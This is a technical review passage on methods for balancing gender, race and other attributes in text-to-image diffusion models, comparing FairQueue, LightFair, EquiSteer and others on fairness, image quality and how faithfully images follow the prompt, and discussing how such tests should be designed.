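*FairQueue* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh et al., 2024) found that balancing an attribute with vectors learned from photographs, as ITI-GEN does, can damage the images. Photographs of smiling and unsmiling people also differ in pose, hair and accessories, and training puts those differences into the vectors too. A moderate number of ITI-GEN's portraits contained several distorted faces, a vague cartoon or a dog.

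To find the cause, Teo and colleagues recorded the cross-attention at each of 50 denoising steps. The learned vectors drew attention to scattered patches and the background, and words unrelated to the attribute, such as "of" and "a", became unusually active. In one example, an ordinary prompt produced the outline of a face by step 15, while ITI-GEN produced an unrelated shape from the same noise.

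Teo and colleagues then switched prompts partway through generation. When they started with the learned vectors and finished with an ordinary description such as "smiling", the image was still disrupted. The reverse order gave good images with the right attribute. The learned vectors therefore disrupt the image mainly while its composition is forming.

The proposed remedy, FairQueue, uses the plain prompt "a headshot of a person" for the first 20% of the denoising steps and the learned prompt for the rest. To compensate for using the learned prompt for fewer steps, FairQueue multiplies the attention to its learned vectors by a constant. In tests on smiling, balance improved as this constant rose, but above 10 the images deteriorated. Switching prompts later than 20% made the balance much worse.

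The table compares the two methods on Stable Diffusion, with 500 starting latents in each of five runs. The fairness discrepancy is 0 when the shares are equal. DreamSim measures how different an image looks from the one the plain prompt produces from the same noise.

| Attribute | Fairness discrepancy, ITI-GEN → FairQueue | FID | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.006 → 0.006 | 78.9 → 78.3 | 0.337 → 0.308 |
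| Young or old | 0.013 → 0.016 | 82.9 → 75.3 | 0.552 → 0.370 |
| Smiling | 0.124 → 0.069 | 88.6 → 80.0 | 0.557 → 0.284 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.014 → 0.025 | 83.5 → 79.4 | 0.486 → 0.391 |
| Gender and skin tone | 0.166 → 0.116 | 59.6 → 54.7 | 0.463 → 0.390 |

FairQueue helped little with gender, probably because the vectors learned for gender were already fairly free of unrelated content. For smiling, it improved both quality and balance, since a picture of a dog or a blurred face can't show the attribute that the operator sampled.

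### Timing, and unequal quality between groups

*LightFair* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also leaves the first sampling steps unchanged. It fine-tunes the text encoder until the vector for a neutral prompt such as "CEO" is equally close to the average image of each group. It uses the original encoder for the first quarter of sampling and the fine-tuned encoder for the rest.

Han and colleagues justify this with a proof that denoising recovers coarse patterns faster than fine detail. They treat occupation as coarse and gender as fine, because gender shows in hair and facial features. In their example images of doctors, gender was still almost impossible to see 30% of the way through denoising. Using the fine-tuned encoder too early added stray objects. Using it too late left the shares about as unbalanced as before, because the attribute had already formed.

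This agrees with FairQueue but seems to contradict FairFlow, which acts only during the first 30% of the process and lost little quality on FLUX.1-dev. The difference may lie in what each method adds. In Teo and colleagues' experiments, the distorted vectors did harm in the first steps, but an ordinary word such as "smiling" did not. FairFlow trains its vectors on pairs of prompts that differ only in the attribute. How early a method can start would then depend on how much its direction contains besides the attribute. An operator who sees damaged compositions with semantic guidance could lengthen SEGA's warm-up.

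Equal numbers do not guarantee equal treatment if the images of one group look worse. *LightFair* therefore reports a *quality gap*, the difference between groups in a score such as CLIP similarity, along with the imbalance in numbers. These are results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, where lower is better for both:

| Method | Gender: imbalance / quality gap | Race: imbalance / quality gap |
|---|---|---|
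| No intervention | 0.73 / 1.90 | 0.54 / 1.60 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.79 / 3.25 | 0.50 / 1.50 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.38 / 2.31 | 0.20 / 1.41 |
| Balancing Act | 0.41 / 1.70 | 0.34 / 1.13 |
| LightFair | 0.30 / 0.99 | 0.18 / 1.06 |

Fine-tuning nearly halved the gender imbalance but widened the quality gap. Fair Diffusion had the widest gap for gender, but its gap varied by 1.15 between runs and the original model's by 0.67, so the increase is uncertain. LightFair has an advantage on this measure because its training includes a term that equalises CLIP scores between groups.

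Han and colleagues found that Fair Diffusion did not reduce the gender imbalance, but Friedrich and colleagues found that it did, and in later tests it more than halved the average gap. Han and colleagues suggest that an excessive correction can move the bias from one group to the other. Their prompts also differed because they added "a person" after each occupation. The disagreement shows how much the outcome depends on wording and settings, so a side effect measured for Fair Diffusion in one configuration may not appear in another.

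### Prompts that need no balancing

A balancing method can also act where the user has already chosen the attribute. Kim and colleagues (2024), who developed weak guidance, generated 300 images for each of eight occupations with prompts such as "a photo of a male doctor". Averaging the figures for each occupation in the supplement by Kim and colleagues gives the following shares of images with the requested gender on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

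| Method | "Female" in the prompt | "Male" in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 100% | 99% |
| Fair Diffusion | 91% | 47% |
| SelfDisc | 100% | 65% |
| UCE | 99% | 87% |
| Fine-tuning | 98% | 95% |
| Weak guidance | 99% | 97% |

With Fair Diffusion, prompts that asked for a man produced one only slightly more than half the time. The researchers seem to have applied the edit to every prompt in a random direction, so about half the edits contradicted the request. On Stable Diffusion 2, with the same settings, the image matched the request 73% of the time for women and 77% for men.

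Random contradictions between the prompt and the edit cannot fully explain why only 29% of the images for "a male pilot" showed men. When both called for a man, at most 58% of the images could have shown one, and that assumes every edit toward "female" succeeded. The edit toward "male" seems to have made some pilots look more feminine, which also fits the 74% women that Fair Diffusion produced for "a pilot" when the two edits were equally likely. One possible cause is SEGA's threshold, which keeps the largest entries of each concept separately and so may not treat "female person" and "male person" symmetrically. Another is the classifier, which could only label faces male or female, even when they mixed features of both.

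Fair Diffusion's lookup table would normally prevent the animals with human features described earlier, but the prompt "a male pilot" would still trigger the edit because it contains "pilot". Methods that change the network's weights have no such table to limit the edit to certain prompts. In the same study, UCE lowered the CLIP score on ordinary COCO captions from 26.42 to 18.10, a far larger drop than Fair Diffusion's.

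*EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own activations to detect whether a prompt states an attribute. It first computes a steering vector for each attribute value from pairs of prompts with and without that value. At the first denoising step, it takes the dot product of this vector with the output of one cross-attention layer at every position and keeps the largest result as a score. The score is much higher for "a photo of a male doctor" than for "a photo of a doctor". If the score exceeds a threshold halfway between the averages for the two kinds of prompt, the model generates the image as usual. Otherwise, the method removes the components of the cross-attention output along the attribute vectors, then adds the vector for a randomly drawn value.

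A test on Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows why this gate is necessary. Adding a vector without the other two components left an average gap of 16.5 points from an even split. Removing the existing signal first reduced the gap to 9.5 points, but prompts for a man then produced one only about 73% of the time, down from about 88%. With the gate, that share rose to more than 99%. The gap for neutral prompts also fell to 5.1 points, which is surprising because the gate should have no effect on them.

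*EquiSteer* also covers newer models. The average gender gap fell from 38.1 to 7.5 points on SDXL and from 47.3 to 9.7 on SANA, a transformer-based model. SANA's CLIP score on COCO captions fell only slightly, from 26.93 to 26.77. But the gate makes one decision for the whole image, so it can't treat two people differently. For prompts with several subjects or a more complex scene, the gap on SANA fell only from 29.5 to 15.5 points.

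A prompt can also imply an attribute without naming it, for example through a place or a period, and a gate calibrated on explicit words may miss this. In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's generation of people after the assistant drew people of several races as German soldiers of the Second World War. Google explained that its tuning to show a range of people had not accounted for prompts that clearly should not show a range. No public information indicates that Gemini used semantic guidance, but any method that automatically decides which prompts to diversify can make the same mistake.

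### Objects and colours that carry an association

Most tests use short prompts about one person, but other words in a prompt have their own associations. *How Bias Binds* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2026) uses the example "an assistant wearing a pink hat". In CLIP's vector space, "pink" is close to images of women and "orange" is closer to images of men. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, adding a scarf to the prompt raised the gender imbalance among assistants from below 0.6 to above 0.9, where 0 is an even split, while adding a briefcase made images of secretaries more balanced.

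Li and colleagues tested several balancing methods on occupations with and without such additions, generating 200 images for each occupation. The VQA score again measures prompt adherence.

| Method | Occupation only: imbalance / VQA score | With an object or colour: imbalance / VQA score |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.69 / 0.74 | 0.69 / 0.63 |
| SelfDisc | 0.62 / 0.61 | 0.61 / 0.58 |
| Balancing Act | 0.68 / 0.64 | 0.73 / 0.62 |
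| FairQueue | 0.03 / 0.33 | 0.04 / 0.45 |
| Context bias control | 0.04 / 0.68 | 0.04 / 0.62 |

Some failures are abrupt and don't show up in averages. Balancing Act had an imbalance of only 0.04 for plain prompts about CEOs, but 0.61 once the prompts included objects or colours. In the example pictures it also added extra hats and gave the clothes the colour meant for a hat. FairQueue balanced almost everything but often failed to show the occupation, with a VQA score of 0.12 for nurses. Teo and colleagues found that it produced good images, but they tested it mainly on headshots of "a person", and that quality evidently does not carry over to these prompts.

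Context bias control is Li and colleagues' own method. For a word's vector c and an attribute's vector s, it removes the part of c that lies along s:

new c = c − (⟨c, s⟩/⟨s, s⟩) × s.

For example, if c is (2, 1) and s is (1, 1), the fraction is 3/2 and the new vector is (0.5, −0.5), which has no component along s. During sampling, the method checks which gender the image leans toward and adds back some of the component for the other gender.

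Removing too much of an attribute can also remove the person from the image. When Li and colleagues removed the "woman" component from all the words in "an assistant" and "a pink hat", the model drew a hat with nobody wearing it. The vector for "woman" also represents a human being, so removing it weakened the request for a person. Semantic guidance that subtracts "female person" has the same problem unless it also adds "male person", as Fair Diffusion does.

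Other associations remained after balancing. Assistants in pink hats often stood in green fields, and people with briefcases wore suits whichever method Li and colleagues used.

### Race, age and combined groups

Balancing gender can change the racial mix of a set of images even if the edit doesn't target race. Suppose 10% of a model's doctors are women, and 30% of the men but only 10% of the women look Asian. The overall Asian share is 28%. If an operator balances gender by generating more of the model's usual female doctors, the share drops to 20%. If the operator instead changes only the gender of people in existing images, it stays at 28%. A same-seed edit such as semantic guidance aims to change only gender, but entanglement can also shift the racial mix toward that of the model's usual female doctors.

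Few studies have directly measured whether balancing one attribute shifts another. Kim and colleagues (2024) used weak guidance to balance gender and race, separately and together, for eight occupations. Balancing both left average gaps of 15.7 points for gender and 7.8 for race, slightly smaller than the 16.3 and 9.0 left by balancing each alone, so the two interventions did not interfere with each other. But their table does not report how race changed when only gender was balanced. The closest evidence comes from d'Audiffret and colleagues, who observed that balancing eyeglasses shifted gender.

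*EquiSteer* balances four attributes at once, with these average gaps from equal shares, in percentage points:

| Attribute | SDXL, before → after | SANA, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 38.1 → 1.2 | 47.3 → 0.9 |
| Race | 19.2 → 4.7 | 23.7 → 11.1 |
| Age | 27.6 → 15.8 | 38.7 → 3.2 |
| Body type | 31.7 → 16.2 | 39.1 → 17.8 |

Balance improved for each attribute, but small gaps for separate attributes do not guarantee that every combination appears. A set of 50 young women and 50 old men is balanced by gender and by age but contains no old women.

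Park and colleagues directly count the eight combinations of two genders and four races. On plain prompts, EFA reduced the deviation ratio from 0.56 to 0.03, so the group furthest from its 12.5% target was typically less than 3 points away. Independent random draws would usually produce a less even set of 160 images, with an average ratio of about 0.06, so they probably assigned an equal number of images to each combination. A service that draws at random would produce more variation.

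With two age groups added, there are 16 combinations, each with a target of 6.25%. At the deviation ratio of 0.05, a group's share could be as low as 1.6% or as high as 10.9%. The background also changed more as attributes were added. PSNR fell from 32.52 for gender alone to 25.58 for gender and race and 24.69 for all three.

### What a fair test of preservation would compare

Some of the changes that these measures penalise are legitimate. When a bearded man is changed to a woman, the beard has to go, and hair and clothing may reasonably change too. Li and colleagues make a related point about prompts, that a correlation can be a meaningful association or an unwanted bias, depending on how sensitive the attribute is. They found that blue hats shifted the gender shares of physicians, and suggest surgical caps as the reason. Penalising every other change would favour a woman's face on an otherwise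 unaltered picture of a man. It would also treat the original image as neutral, although the model's associations shaped its clothes and setting too.

This defence has limits. A man's race doesn't require his house to be dilapidated, especially when the prompt calls him successful, though race and wealth may be correlated in the training photographs. Whether a correlated feature should change with the attribute is partly a value judgement, like choosing a target distribution, and an operator would have to make it for each feature.

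Same-seed comparison is a sensible way to measure changes to the background, provided it covers only images whose attribute changed. A method that leaves every image unaltered also preserves the background, so two methods are comparable only at similar success rates. Both methods should also run at the same effective guidance scale.

When the person has to change, the original image is the wrong reference for clothing, hair and age. A better test would compare the steered women with a suitable set of female doctors, for example in the spread of their ages or the share wearing a white coat. Comparing them with images from the prompt "a female doctor" would show whether steering adds to the model's existing stereotypes. To check whether the result is free of stereotypes, a tester would instead need photographs or an explicit standard.

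Changes also matter more when they fall on one group. Suppose one method alters the houses of four racial groups equally, with an LPIPS of 0.10 for each. Another scores 0.04 for three groups and 0.20 for the fourth, whose houses now look neglected. The second method changes the images less on average (0.08), but it has created a new association between race and poverty. To detect this, a tester would label the condition of the houses after steering and compare it between groups. The tester would also compare image quality and the shares of every attribute that the method was supposed to leave unchanged.
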